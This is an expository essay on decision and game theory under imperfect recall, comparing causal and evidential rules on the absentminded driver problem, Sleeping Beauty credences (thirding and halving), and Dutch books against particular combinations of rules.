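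The two papers differ in how they handle the player's uncertainty about where she is. The earlier paper divides by the expected number of visits, which gives the payoff she expects once she is at the information set. In the later paper, Tewolde and colleagues leave out the division and measure everything from before the start. Suppose a player has a one in a thousand chance of reaching a decision point, and her planned action there gives her a payoff 1 lower than another action would. The gain from switching is 1 when measured at the decision point, but 0.001 when measured from before the start.

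Both methods favour the same actions at a point that the player reaches. If she never reaches it, the gain calculated from the start is zero whatever she does, so any action is acceptable. Calculating the gain from the decision point would mean dividing by the number of visits, which is zero. They think that the view from the start suits teams and AI agents better, and that the view from the decision point may suit people, who care about their current selves.

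This also helps with an objection from Schwarz, who argues that the driver may not hold *c* fixed while he varies *b*, because *c* is the probability with which he continues at any intersection, including this one. Schwarz has in mind the driver's credence that he is at the first intersection, which Schwarz puts at 1 − c/2 by dividing the probability of each trip among its visits. That credence depends on how the driver acts at the first intersection, where he may be now. But the undivided sum, b(4 − 3c) + c(4 − 3b), contains no credence. In the first term, he chooses at the first intersection and *c* describes what he does at the second. In the second term, he chooses at the second intersection and *c* describes what he did at the first. So *c* always refers to the other intersection, and a causal driver can consistently hold it fixed. One may still doubt that he should, since he expects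 to act alike at both, but that doubt applies to causal decision theory in general.

### Why two thirds, if every choice is equally good

At c = 2/3 the slope in *b* is zero, so continuing, exiting and every mixture of the two are worth 8/5. The driver is therefore indifferent between keeping to 2/3 and choosing any other probability of continuing at this intersection.

Schwarz turns this into a problem about belief. If the driver is certain that *c* = 2/3, he ought to be indifferent between exiting and continuing. He knows that he would reason the same way at the other intersection, so he ought to be indifferent there too. But someone who is indifferent might do anything, so it is unclear how he can be certain that he continues there with probability 2/3. Being slightly wrong would matter, because he should exit for certain if *c* were 0.7 and continue for certain if it were 0.6.

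The driver also cannot work out *c* before choosing, because predicting his choice at the other intersection requires the same reasoning he is in the middle of. Schwarz notes that guessing does not help. The driver could have foreseen whatever he would choose in complete ignorance of *c*, and unless that choice is exactly 2/3, foreseeing it gives him a reason to choose something else.

This kind of indifference is familiar in game theory. If your opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays each move a third of the time, you do equally well with any move, yet the only equilibrium is for both of you to play each move a third of the time. A common interpretation treats such an equilibrium as a condition on what the players can consistently expect, without claiming that their expectations motivate them to randomise. On this reading, 2/3 is the only probability the driver could expect himself to use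 without that expectation giving him a reason to deviate from it. That answers the charge that 2/3 is arbitrary, but it doesn't explain what makes him use it.

Aumann, Hart and Perry can give a better answer, because their driver made a plan. In the bar he chose to continue with probability 2/3, which was strictly better there than any other choice. At the intersection he asks only whether he should now do something different, and because he is indifferent, he has no reason to. He is also certain from the plan that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, so he does not need to deduce it on the spot.

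I think this succeeds, but it limits what the causal rule can do. This driver already worked out 2/3 in the bar, and the rule only confirms that he may carry on with it. The rule cannot do this for a driver who has made no plan or has forgotten it. He could stop and work out the best plan from the beginning, which would give him 2/3, but he would then be choosing a policy for the whole trip, and the causal rule evaluates single acts.

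### Comparing the other options

Schwarz has two further complaints about the method. The first is that it does not rank the options that are not best. The calculation in the bar values a fair coin at 1.25, always continuing at 1 and always exiting at 0, which is useful to a driver who has to pay for his coins or has only a few to choose from. The causal driver who expects to continue with probability *c* = 2/3 values all three at 8/5. For other values of *c* he ranks them, but the order depends on *c*. He values a single toss of a fair coin at (2 + *c*)/(1 + *c*), which is at least 1.5 and so never equals the 1.25 calculated in the bar.

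A defender of the causal rule can say that these answer different questions. In the bar, the driver compares ways of making the whole trip, while at the intersection he compares single acts, taking the rest of his behaviour as settled. If he wants to know what a coin is worth to him when used at every intersection, he should do the calculation from the bar. The complaint is fair only if the causal rule was meant to replace that calculation.

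The other complaint is mistaken. Schwarz claims that no choice is stable if there is also a motel at the first exit, so that exiting there is worth 1 instead of 0. The value of the driver's choice at the first intersection is then (1 − b) + b(4 − 3c), and the slope in *b* has the same sign as 3 − 6c, which is zero at c = 1/2. The ex ante payoff becomes 1 + 3p − 3p², which also peaks at 1/2, so the method still works.

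### A promise of ten on a road that pays one

The causal rule can lead a player to choose badly if the player treats its payoff estimates as exact. Tewolde and colleagues estimate the ex ante payoff of a causal deviation by starting from the payoff of the current strategy and adding, for each action, the change in its probability times the payoff's partial derivative with respect to that probability. They warn that this linear approximation can give unreasonable payoffs for choices far from the current strategy.

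Suppose a road has *n* exits that all look alike. Taking any exit gives a payoff of 1, and driving past all of them gives 0. A driver who always continues is certain to pass every exit. Exiting at any one of them would be worth 1, so the sum for exiting is *n*, while the sum for continuing is 0. His estimated payoff from exiting is therefore *n*, although the highest possible payoff is 1.

With ten exits, the estimate compares with the true payoff as follows:

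| Probability of exiting at each intersection | Estimated payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

The estimate is accurate for small changes, because the driver will hardly ever get a second chance to exit on the same trip. For large changes, it counts the same success many times, because it adds up the values of exiting at each of the ten intersections, although a driver can leave the road only once.

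The error comes from adding up the values at each visit, which are individually correct. Dividing 10 by the ten visits gives 1, which is what a driver at an unknown exit would get by leaving there. So a causal driver who reasons from where he is would not expect an impossible payoff.

Someone who uses the undivided estimate can reply that it is meant to test whether a strategy is an equilibrium, so it only has to show correctly whether some change would help. Because the estimate is a straight line, if a large change raises it, a small change in the same direction does too, and for small changes the estimate is accurate. The estimate of 10 is false, but it correctly shows that always continuing on this road is a mistake and that exiting a little more often would raise the payoff. For the same reason, a player testing a strategy only has to check definite actions. If none of them beats the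 current strategy on the estimate, no mixture of them can.

The reply is sound, but a player who wants to improve her strategy also needs to know how far to change it, and she can't learn that from the estimate. On the original road, a driver who always continues gets 1 and has an estimate of 3 for exiting. If he responds by exiting at every intersection he sees, he ends up in the disastrous area with 0. Continuing would then have the higher estimate, and if he switched completely each time, he would alternate between the two for ever. If he instead made small enough changes to his plan between trips, always towards the action with the higher estimate, his ex ante payoff would rise each time and his probability of continuing would approach 2/3.

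## The evidential rule: choosing at every intersection at once

Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver knows that he reasons the same way at both intersections, yet when he considers changing his choice at one, he holds his choice at the other fixed. If a driver who follows the evidential rule finds himself choosing something new at one intersection, he expects to make the same new choice at the other.

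The case for this is stronger than for the psychological twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The twins are two people, and some difference between them might lead them to act differently. The driver is one person with one set of preferences, and because both intersections belong to the same information set, he knows the same things at both. The same arguments are available to him at each intersection, and nothing he knows or wants could make him respond to them differently. Tewolde and colleagues treat the player's choice now as evidence of both what she did on earlier visits and what she will do on later ones.

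If the driver decides at one intersection to continue with probability 1/2, he can expect to make the same decision at the other. The coin tosses that carry out these decisions are independent, so getting heads at one intersection is no evidence about the toss at the other. The argument covers only choices that come from his reasoning. If his hand slips on the wheel at one intersection, that is no evidence that it slips at the other.

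### Changing every visit

In an EDT deviation, a player changes her action probabilities at one of her information sets and uses the new probabilities every time she reaches it. She keeps her behaviour at her other information sets, and the other players keep their strategies. The result is a behavioural strategy that she could have chosen before the game, so it has an ex ante payoff. In an EDT equilibrium, no player can raise her ex ante payoff with such a deviation.

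A player who has already reached an information set can still rank her options by a payoff calculated from the start. In their 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues show that she would get the same ranking if she considered only the plays that pass through the set. What she does there can't change her chance of reaching it or the payoff from any play that misses it, so leaving out the other plays only subtracts a fixed amount from each option's payoff and divides the result by a fixed probability. This assumes that she weighs whole plays by their probability. A player who combines the evidential rule with thirding, which counts visits instead, can rank the options differently, and the results below do not apply to her.

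On the two-exit road, the evidential driver maximises 4p − 3p², the same formula he used at the bar. He therefore chooses p = 2/3 whatever he planned before, which makes 2/3 the only EDT equilibrium. More generally, when a single player has only one information set, changing her behaviour there changes her whole strategy, so the EDT equilibria are exactly the best plans.

A causal driver who expects to continue with probability 2/3 is indifferent between continuing and exiting, but the evidential driver strictly prefers 2/3 to any other probability. He can work this out at the intersection even if he has forgotten his plan or never made one, and he can rank the other options too. If he has no coin to randomise with, he prefers continuing to exiting and, unlike the causal driver, has no reason to change his mind afterwards. He would have reached the same answers in the bar, because the calculation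 is the same.

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver, who wanted to switch from 2/3 to 1/3, did only part of this calculation. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, reads their argument as implicitly evidential, because the driver assumes that the probability he chooses now also applies at the other exit. But the driver keeps the credence of 3/5 that he calculated from his old plan. For an evidential driver, choosing 1/3 now is also evidence of what he did at any intersection he has passed, so this credence should change too.

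### A plan that no single change can improve

The two rules give different answers on a longer road. In Tewolde and colleagues' tree for a three-exit driver, the third exit is worth 6, and the first two exits and driving past all three are worth 0. (Their text puts home at the second exit, but the tree and the payoff formula put it at the third.) The ex ante payoff is 6p²(1 − p).

Suppose a causal driver plans always to exit. When he reaches an intersection, it must be the first. Exiting there is worth 0. If he continues, he expects to exit at the next intersection as planned, which is also worth 0, so he has no reason to change his plan. Always exiting is therefore a CDT equilibrium, although it earns him nothing.

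An evidential driver with the same plan expects to use any new probability at all three intersections:

| New probability of continuing | Expected payoff if he uses it on this visit only | Expected payoff if he uses it on every visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.889 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

He switches to continuing with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 8/9. To get home, he has to continue twice and then exit. If he plans to always exit, changing his choice at one intersection can't get him home, but even a very small probability of continuing can if he uses it at every intersection.

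The last row shows that an evidential player must consider randomising when she tests a plan. Continuing for certain at every intersection takes the driver past his home, so neither definite action does better than always exiting. A causal player needs to check only the definite actions.

With slightly different payoffs, the causal rule lets the driver keep a plan that is worse than another plan that involves no randomising. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a road on which the first two exits are still worth 0, the third is worth 10, and driving past all three is worth 1. The ex ante payoff is p³ + 10p²(1 − p). Always exiting is worth 0, and it is still a CDT equilibrium because a driver who continues at just one intersection only reaches another exit worth 0. But he could get 1 by never turning off. His best plan is to continue with probability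 20/27, which is worth about 1.83.

In these equilibria, the causal driver is indifferent between exiting and continuing only because he is certain that he would exit at every later intersection. If he allows for even a 1% chance of continuing by mistake at each intersection, continuing now becomes strictly better, because it might lead him home. Game theorists often set aside equilibria that depend on players never making mistakes, and a defender of the causal rule could do the same here.

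### Left and right

That defence does not work in the following game, which is constructed for illustration. A player chooses left or right twice and can't tell the two choices apart. She gets 2 if she goes right both times, 1 if she goes left both times, and 0 if her choices do not match. If she goes right with probability *r*, her ex ante payoff is

2r² + (1 − r)² = 3r² − 2r + 1.

Suppose she plans always to go left. If she is a causal player and considers going right, she still expects her other choice to be left, whether or not she has already made it. Going right would give her 0 instead of 1, so she strictly prefers left. She still prefers left if she might go right at the other choice by mistake, as long as she thinks the probability of that is below 1/3. An evidential player expects that if she goes right here, she goes right there too, for a payoff of 2, so she switches.

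The game has three CDT equilibria but only one EDT equilibrium:

| Plan | Ex ante payoff | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | yes | no |
| Right with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | yes | no |
| Always right | 2 | yes | yes |

Going right with probability 1/3 is the worst plan she could have. It is a CDT equilibrium because left and right are both worth 2/3 at this choice if she expects to follow the plan at the other one.

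The payoffs come from a game that Tewolde and colleagues use for another purpose. In their version, the player knows which choice she is making, but by the second she has forgotten what she did at the first. The two choices belong to different information sets, and always going left passes both tests. An evidential player who considers going right at the first choice holds her second choice fixed at left, just as a causal player does, and expects 0. The same is true if she considers going right at the second. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the loss can be arbitrarily large, since always going left would still pass if the payoff for going right twice were a million instead of 2.

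This result is awkward for anyone who accepts the evidential rule on the grounds that the same reasoning leads to the same choice. Suppose the player makes her first choice in a blue room and her second in a green one. The colours don't affect the payoffs, and the argument for going right is equally good in both rooms. If she accepted it in the blue room, she would probably accept it in the green one. But the colours let her tell the choices apart, so under the rule her choice in one room no longer counts as evidence about her choice in the other, and always going left becomes an EDT equilibrium.

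The rule also holds other players' strategies fixed. If two psychological twins play a Prisoner's Dilemma as separate players, defecting is the only EDT equilibrium, although under the usual form of evidential decision theory they would cooperate. The game-theoretic rule applies evidential reasoning only to repeated visits to one information set. One reason for this limit is that the game tree does not specify how strongly choices at different information sets are correlated, whereas a behavioural strategy requires the same probabilities on every visit to a single information set.

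### The slope and the whole curve

Both rules can be explained with a graph of the ex ante payoff against the player's probability of taking one of two actions at an information set, with everything else held fixed. Her current plan is a point on this curve. A causal player uses only the slope at that point, because the value of a change on a single visit depends on the partial derivatives of the payoff. An evidential player compares the payoff at that point with the payoff at every other point on the curve.

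On the two-exit road, the curve has a single peak at 2/3. Wherever the causal driver starts, the slope points towards the peak, and it is zero only there, so the two rules give the same plan. The same is true of any curve that bends downwards throughout, because such a curve has no lower peaks and no flat places on the way up.

The curve for the three-exit road starts at 0, rises to 8/9 and falls back to 0. Its slope, 6p(2 − 3p), is zero at the top and also at p = 0. A causal driver who always exits, so that p = 0, would raise his expected payoff by increasing p slightly, but he can't learn that from the slope at that point.

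In the left–right game, the curve falls from 1 at the left end to 2/3 at r = 1/3, then rises to 2 at the right end. A causal player at the left end stays there because any small step lowers the curve's value. She also stays at the minimum, because the slope there is zero.

These cases differ in how large a change the player has to consider. If an evidential player looked only at small changes, she would still leave the foot of the hill and the bottom of the valley, because any small step from either raises her payoff. But she would stay at the left end. To find a better plan from there, she has to consider going right with probability above 2/3, where her payoff on the far side of the valley rises above 1.

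### Why a best plan passes both tests

Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. In their 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues credit the single-player result to 2022 work by two of their co-authors, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. The 2024 paper extends the result to games with several players.

The first half follows from the definitions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching to another strategy. An EDT deviation changes a player's behaviour at only one information set, but the result is still another strategy, so she doesn't gain from it either.

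For the second half, suppose that a player is in an EDT equilibrium but the causal rule gives her a reason to change. Then at some information set there are new probabilities for which the causal estimate shows a gain *G* above zero. Let her move only a fraction ε of the way from her current probabilities to the new ones, but on every visit. Her ex ante payoff changes by

εG + terms in ε², ε³ and so on.

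When ε is small enough, the first term outweighs all the others, so the change is positive. This EDT deviation therefore raises her payoff, which contradicts the assumption that she was in an EDT equilibrium.

For example, suppose a driver on the two-exit road tosses a fair coin at each intersection and considers continuing for certain instead. Under the causal rule, he estimates a gain of 0.5. If he moves a fraction ε of the way toward continuing for certain on every visit, his payoff is 1.25 + 0.5ε − 0.75ε². Moving the whole way would lower his payoff from 1.25 to 1, so an evidential driver rejects that change. But moving a tenth of the way raises it to 1.2925, and moving a third of the way gives him the best plan.

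The converse of the theorem is false. Always exiting on the three-exit road is a CDT equilibrium but not an EDT equilibrium. Always going left is an EDT equilibrium when the player can tell her choices apart, but it is not her best plan.

Tewolde and colleagues give one game with both kinds of gap. At her first information set, the player chooses L, C or R. If she chooses L, she returns to the same information set without knowing that she has been there before. At a second information set, she chooses X or Y. She gets 5 for the sequence L, R, X, 1 for the sequence R, Y, and 0 for anything else.

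If she plans C and X, she gets 0. Changing her choice on one visit can't improve this, because she earns the 5 only by choosing L on one visit and R on the next, so the plan is a CDT equilibrium. An evidential player would change to choosing L or R with equal probability on every visit, which produces L and then R a quarter of the time and is worth 5/4. If she plans R and Y, she gets 1. Changing her behaviour at either information set alone can't improve this, so the plan is an EDT equilibrium. The best plan is to choose L or R with equal probability and then X, which is worth 5/4, but to switch to it from R and Y she has to change her behaviour at both information sets.

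An evidential player with more than one information set can therefore get stuck as well. Tewolde and colleagues compare her to a team in which each member chooses the probabilities for a different information set and all members receive the same payoff. The Nash equilibria of this team game are exactly the EDT equilibria of the original game. In equilibrium, each member makes the best choice given what the others do, but the team's combination of choices may still be poor.

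Without absentmindedness, the EDT and CDT equilibria are the same. The two rules differ only in how they treat other visits to the same information set, and here a play passes through each information set at most once. With everything else fixed, the ex ante payoff is therefore linear in the player's probabilities at an information set, so the terms in ε² and above vanish and the causal estimate, which is based on the slope, is exact for changes of any size. For instance, if the left–right player can tell her choices apart and plans to go left at the second, her payoff is the probability that she goes left at the first.

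Forgetting alone therefore does not make the two rules differ. The left–right player who can tell her choices apart still forgets the first one, yet she would choose the same way under both rules.

### Evidence without influence

Aumann, Hart and Perry object that the driver's choice at one exit does not control his choice at the other. This objection is even stronger against the evidential rule than against Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, because the evidential rule also treats the driver's current choice as the one he made at any exit he has already passed.

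Suppose the driver has no coin, plans to continue, and is in fact at the second intersection. Turning off would take him home, for a payoff of 4, and driving on would take him to the motel, for a payoff of 1. Under the evidential rule he values exiting at 0, because choosing to exit would be evidence that he exits at the first intersection and so must be there now. To a causal theorist this looks perverse. The driver would be refusing the road home because of what taking it would suggest about where he is, even though turning off can't change whether he has already passed the first exit.

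An evidential theorist can reply by comparing the driver with a passenger who sleeps through the trip, wakes at one of the two intersections at random and can grab the wheel once. Unless she does, the driver will continue at both. For her, turning off is worth 2 on average and driving on is worth 1, as in the causal calculation. Unlike the driver's decision, hers is not linked to what happens at the other intersection. If the driver is the sort of person who is persuaded by this argument to exit, he exits at the first intersection and never reaches the second, so nobody who consistently follows the argument gets home.

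The causal theorist is right that the exit leads to the same place whoever is steering, but this doesn't tell the driver what to do, because he doesn't know which exit it is. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains, but neither the driver nor the left–right player has an option that is better in every case. The player's better option is the one that matches her other choice. Under the causal rule, her decision therefore depends on what she expects that other choice to be, and she bases that expectation on how she reasons. If she seriously considers going right here, she can no longer be sure that her other choice is left.

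A defender of the causal rule can answer that the player is only testing her plan. She asks whether acting differently once would help, without having to believe that she will do it. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* left room for such a test. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), which represents games as networks of linked variables, keeps the test's main assumption, Aumann's view that the driver controls only her current action. But it gives her a single decision rule for both junctions, since she doesn't know which one she is facing. If she replaced that rule, she would change her behaviour at both, as in an EDT deviation. A causal theorist can accept that she has only one rule and still deny that she replaces it whenever she acts.

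Evidential players also get higher payoffs in these games. In Newcomb's problem, causal theorists reply that the game rewards irrational people. They cannot say this about the left–right game, because the payoff depends only on the player's own two choices. A better reply is that always going left was a bad plan from the start. A causal player who makes the best plan and remembers it loses nothing. The rules give different results for a player who starts with a poor plan or must decide without one.

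The evidential argument does not require perfect correlation between such a player's choices. Suppose a three-exit driver who plans always to exit considers continuing with probability *q* instead. He thinks there is a probability *k* that he would do the same at the later intersections, and that otherwise he would exit there as planned. His expected payoff is then k × 6q²(1 − q). For any *k* above zero, this is still highest at q = 2/3, where it is better than exiting. The left–right player needs stronger evidence, because if she plans to go left, staying with that plan is already worth 1. Going right now is worth 2k, so she should switch only if she thinks it more likely than not that her other choice would change as well.

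## What the driver should believe about where he is

The evidential driver gets a 2/3 chance of continuing by weighing each possible trip by its probability. The causal driver gets the same figure by counting visits to intersections. If they exchanged methods, neither would get 2/3. A driver who chooses a decision rule must therefore also choose a way to form credences about where he is. Philosophers have debated such credences mainly using a problem with simpler numbers.

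### Sleeping Beauty

Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Piccione and Rubinstein described an early version of this Sleeping Beauty problem in 1997, and the philosopher Adam Elga made it famous in 2000. A driver who tosses a fair coin at the first intersection is in much the same position, because he reaches one intersection if the coin lands one way and two if it lands the other.

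Thirders answer 1/3 because a hundred runs of the experiment produce about 50 wakings after heads and 100 after tails. Elga also argued for 1/3 without relying on frequencies. The coin makes no difference until Tuesday, so the experimenters could toss it on Monday evening. If they told Beauty that it was Monday, she should give heads a credence of 1/2, since the coin would not have been tossed yet. So heads-and-Monday is as likely as tails-and-Monday. After tails she cannot tell Monday from Tuesday, so tails-and-Tuesday is equally likely too, and each of the three gets 1/3.

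Halfers answer 1/2. David Lewis argued in 2001 that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. His kind of halfer divides the 1/2 for tails between the two days. If she then learns it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3. Zhang (2026) accepts this figure in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* and replies to Elga that a Monday toss gives Beauty extra information, because she would know that nobody had tossed the coin yet. This is hard to accept, because the coin is fair whichever evening they toss it, and by Monday it has affected nothing she could notice. "Double halfers" avoid the problem by keeping 1/2 before and after she learns the day, but they have to give up the standard rule for updating on new information.

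Conitzer's lecture slides *Sleeping Beauty and games of imperfect recall* describe cheap sensors beside a motorway that detect wildlife and keep no record. A bird typically sets off a sensor once and a deer does so twice. If birds and deer are equally common, two signals in three come from deer, so a thirder would give odds of two to one that a deer caused the latest signal. A halfer can agree if the deer's two signals come from different sensors, because any particular sensor might then have stayed silent and is more likely to go off when a deer passes than when a bird does, whereas Beauty was certain to wake.

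### Credences for any game

Tewolde and colleagues state both views as formulas for any single-player game. Generalised thirding gives a credence to each decision point *h* in the player's information set *I*:

credence in *h* = (probability of reaching *h*) / (expected number of visits to *I*).

Generalised double halving gives a credence to each ending *z* that the player can reach by way of *I*:

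credence in *z* = (probability of *z*) / (probability of reaching *I* at least once).

Both use the probabilities of the player's current strategy. The formula for halving implies "double" halving, in which Beauty's credence in heads is still 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. Learning this puts her in a new information set that contains only Monday, and she reaches that set whether the coin lands heads or tails.

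The driver always reaches at least one intersection, so double halving leaves the probabilities of his three endings as they were in the bar. Thirding multiplies each probability by the number of intersections he visits on the way to that ending, then divides by the expected number of visits, 1 + *p*.

| | Thirding | Double halving |
|---|---|---|
| Trip ends in the disastrous area | (1 − p)/(1 + p) | 1 − p |
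| Trip ends at home | 2p(1 − p)/(1 + p) | p(1 − p) |
| Trip ends at the motel | 2p²/(1 + p) | p² |
| He is at the first intersection | 1/(1 + p) | 1 − p/2 |
| The same, when p = 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |

Double halving assigns credences only to whole trips, so the last two entries in its column also depend on the assumption that the driver divides each trip's credence evenly among its visits. Schwarz works out an odd result of this in his 2008 draft. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 has a credence of 1/3 that he is at the first intersection and about to continue. Given that he is at the first intersection, he therefore thinks it only 1/2 likely that he will continue, although he knows that his coin gives him a 2/3 chance of continuing. If he continues with probability *p*, this conditional credence is *p*/(2 − *p*). Under thirding, it equals the coin's known chance.

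### Two decision rules, two ways of forming credences

Consider an evidential driver who counts visits. Whatever probability he chooses now, he expects to have used at any intersection he has passed, so his choice also settles his credences. From the thirding column, he expects

[4 × 2p(1 − p) + 2p²]/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

This is highest at *p* = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, where it is about 1.67. So he plans in the bar to continue with probability 2/3 and changes to 0.53 on the road. He expects 1.67 from the change, but continuing with probability 0.53 averages only 1.28 per trip, less than the 1.33 from his plan.

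His mistake is to count the second visit twice. Under the evidential rule, he already values a choice by its effects at both intersections. If he also uses thirding, he counts a trip with two visits as two trips. Under the best plan, a third of his trips end in the disastrous area, but each of these includes only one visit, so they account for only a fifth of his visits. A driver who averages over visits therefore underrates the danger of turning off and does so too often.

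An evidential driver who uses double halving counts each trip once. His expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², the same as in the original plan, so he chooses p = 2/3. Schwarz concluded in 2008 that the driver's problem is a paradox only for thirders.

That conclusion assumes the evidential rule. Under the causal rule, thirding supports the plan of continuing with probability 2/3, and halfing undermines it. Suppose the driver has adopted that plan and, as a halfer, thinks he is at the first intersection with probability 2/3. Continuing has an expected payoff of 2 at the first intersection, given his plan for the second, and a payoff of 1 at the second, so he values continuing at 5/3. Exiting yields 0 at the first and 4 at the second, so he values exiting at 4/3. Since he values continuing more, he would abandon the best plan and drive on.

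If *c* is the probability with which he expects to continue at the other intersection, this driver is indifferent only when 4 − 6.5c + 1.5c² = 0, which gives *c* ≈ 0.74. Schwarz's draft has the same threshold but replaces the coin's known chance with the halfer's *p*/(2 − *p*). At the threshold, tossing any coin is then worse than exiting or continuing outright, so no probability is stable. Schwarz treated this combination only tentatively. *Lost memories and useless coins*, which superseded the draft, argues that all four combinations lead to different solutions.

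These are the results if the driver uses the coin's known chance throughout:

| Decision rule | Credences | Probability of continuing | Value at the intersection | Average per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | thirding | 0.53 | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Evidential | halving | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Causal | thirding | 0.67 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Causal | halving | 0.74 | 1.49 | 1.32 |

Two of the combinations give 2/3, and this pattern is not special to the driver. As Tewolde and colleagues state it, the theorem that a best plan passes both tests pairs the evidential rule with double halving and the causal rule with thirding. It comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 working paper, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*

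### Bets that lose either way

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers in 2004, and Conitzer teaches it with these stakes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | −12 | +13 |
| Bet on Monday | +11 | −10 |
| Bet on Tuesday | none | −10 |
| Total | −1 | −7 |

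Everyone accepts the Sunday bet, because it gains 0.50 on average. When Beauty wakes, a causal halfer values the bet she is offered at ½ × 11 − ½ × 10, or 0.50, so she accepts it at every waking. Counting the Sunday bet, she loses 1 on heads or 7 on tails. A causal thirder values the same waking bet at −3 and declines.

An evidential halfer also declines. If she accepts now, she expects to accept on the other day too, so she would lose 20 on tails. Her expected payoff from accepting is therefore ½ × 11 − ½ × 20 = −4.50. Frank Arntzenius pointed out in 2002 that such a halfer need not bet at even odds, and Kai Draper and Joel Pust used the point against Hitchcock's Dutch book in 2008.

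Rachael Briggs built a book against evidential thirders in 2010. Zhang gives its payoffs with a small bonus added to every bet so that Beauty strictly prefers to accept. With the bonus set at 1 (and doubled for heads on Sunday), they are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | +17 | −14 |
| Bet on Monday | −19 | +6 |
| Bet on Tuesday | none | +6 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The evidential thirder thinks tails is twice as likely as heads and expects to win twice if the coin landed tails. She values accepting the waking bet at ⅓ × (−19) + ⅔ × 12, or about 1.67, so she accepts and is certain to lose 2 overall. A causal thirder expects to lose about 2.33 on the waking bet, so she declines it.

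Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains the pattern by counting how many times each kind of reasoner includes the number of wakings. Suppose a course of events has prior probability *P* and includes *N* wakings, and a bet gains *X* each time Beauty accepts it. Her average gain from always accepting is the sum of *P* × *N* × *X* over all courses of events. A causal thirder gets the factor *N* from her credences, and an evidential halfer gets it from her payoffs. An evidential thirder includes it twice, and a causal halfer leaves it out. Briggs proved that the causal thirder and the evidential halfer are safe from Dutch books, but her proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking.

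A fair test also requires that the bookmaker know no more than Beauty does. Hitchcock illustrated this with a bad argument against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on heads. On Monday, she pays 20 for one that returns 30 on tails, so she is certain to lose 5. But the bookmaker has to know that it is Monday to avoid selling her the second bet twice. If Beauty knows how he works, she can infer from his offer that it is Monday. Her credence in tails then drops to 1/2, and she declines the bet.

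Zhang defends halfing by arguing that the causal rule does not suit Beauty's problem. He says the rule normally applies to things already settled, like the money in Newcomb's boxes, whereas on Monday her Tuesday choice is still to come. But causal theorists hold fixed whatever a choice does not affect, past or future, and the drug prevents Monday's choice from affecting Tuesday's. Zhang also suggests that a causal halfer who learns of the bets in advance can refuse to take part. Refusing would save her money, but she would be judging the whole series of bets beforehand, and the book depends on how she judges them one at a time.

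His other argument is that her losses grow if tails brings a hundred wakings instead of two. At Conitzer's stakes, she would then lose 1,000 on the waking bets. This is a serious problem for the causal halfer, but she can escape it by giving up either halfing or the causal rule. These Dutch books count against pairs of rules and don't refute either rule on its own.

### A white room and a black room

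Conitzer's own Dutch book is meant to guarantee that the evidential theorist loses money whatever her credences. Beauty now wakes on both days, in coloured rooms, and still forgets Monday by Tuesday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday, the bookmaker offers Beauty a bet in which she wins 22 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses 20 if not. Each time she wakes, he offers a second bet only if the room is white or black. In that bet, she loses 24 if Tuesday's room is grey and wins 9 if not.

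If Tuesday's room is grey, Beauty gets the waking bet once, and her total is 22 − 24 = −2. Otherwise she gets it twice, and her total is −20 + 18 = −2.

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. The rooms may be white then grey, white then black, or black then white. Each sequence includes exactly one white waking, so thirders and halfers should agree on 1/3 for each. A causal Beauty values the bet at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and declines. An evidential Beauty reasons that the colours are irrelevant to her choice, so if she accepts here she also accepts in a black room. She counts 18 instead of 9 and gets ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, so she accepts the bet and loses.

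Always accepting the waking bet loses 3 on average, so her reasoning is flawed. According to Conitzer, she considers a biased selection of black rooms. The bet costs her money in a black room only if the sequence is black then grey, and she has ruled that sequence out because her room is white. She therefore counts the black rooms where accepting pays and leaves out those where it loses money. In a black room she makes the same mistake about white ones.

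Beauty can avoid the Dutch book if her choice in one room is no evidence about her choice in a room of another colour. Tewolde and colleagues' evidential rule limits evidence in this way, because white and black rooms belong to different information sets. Conitzer finds this limit unreasonable, because if we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of some difference between the two sides. Beauty might even have a brain scan showing that room colour doesn't influence her decisions.

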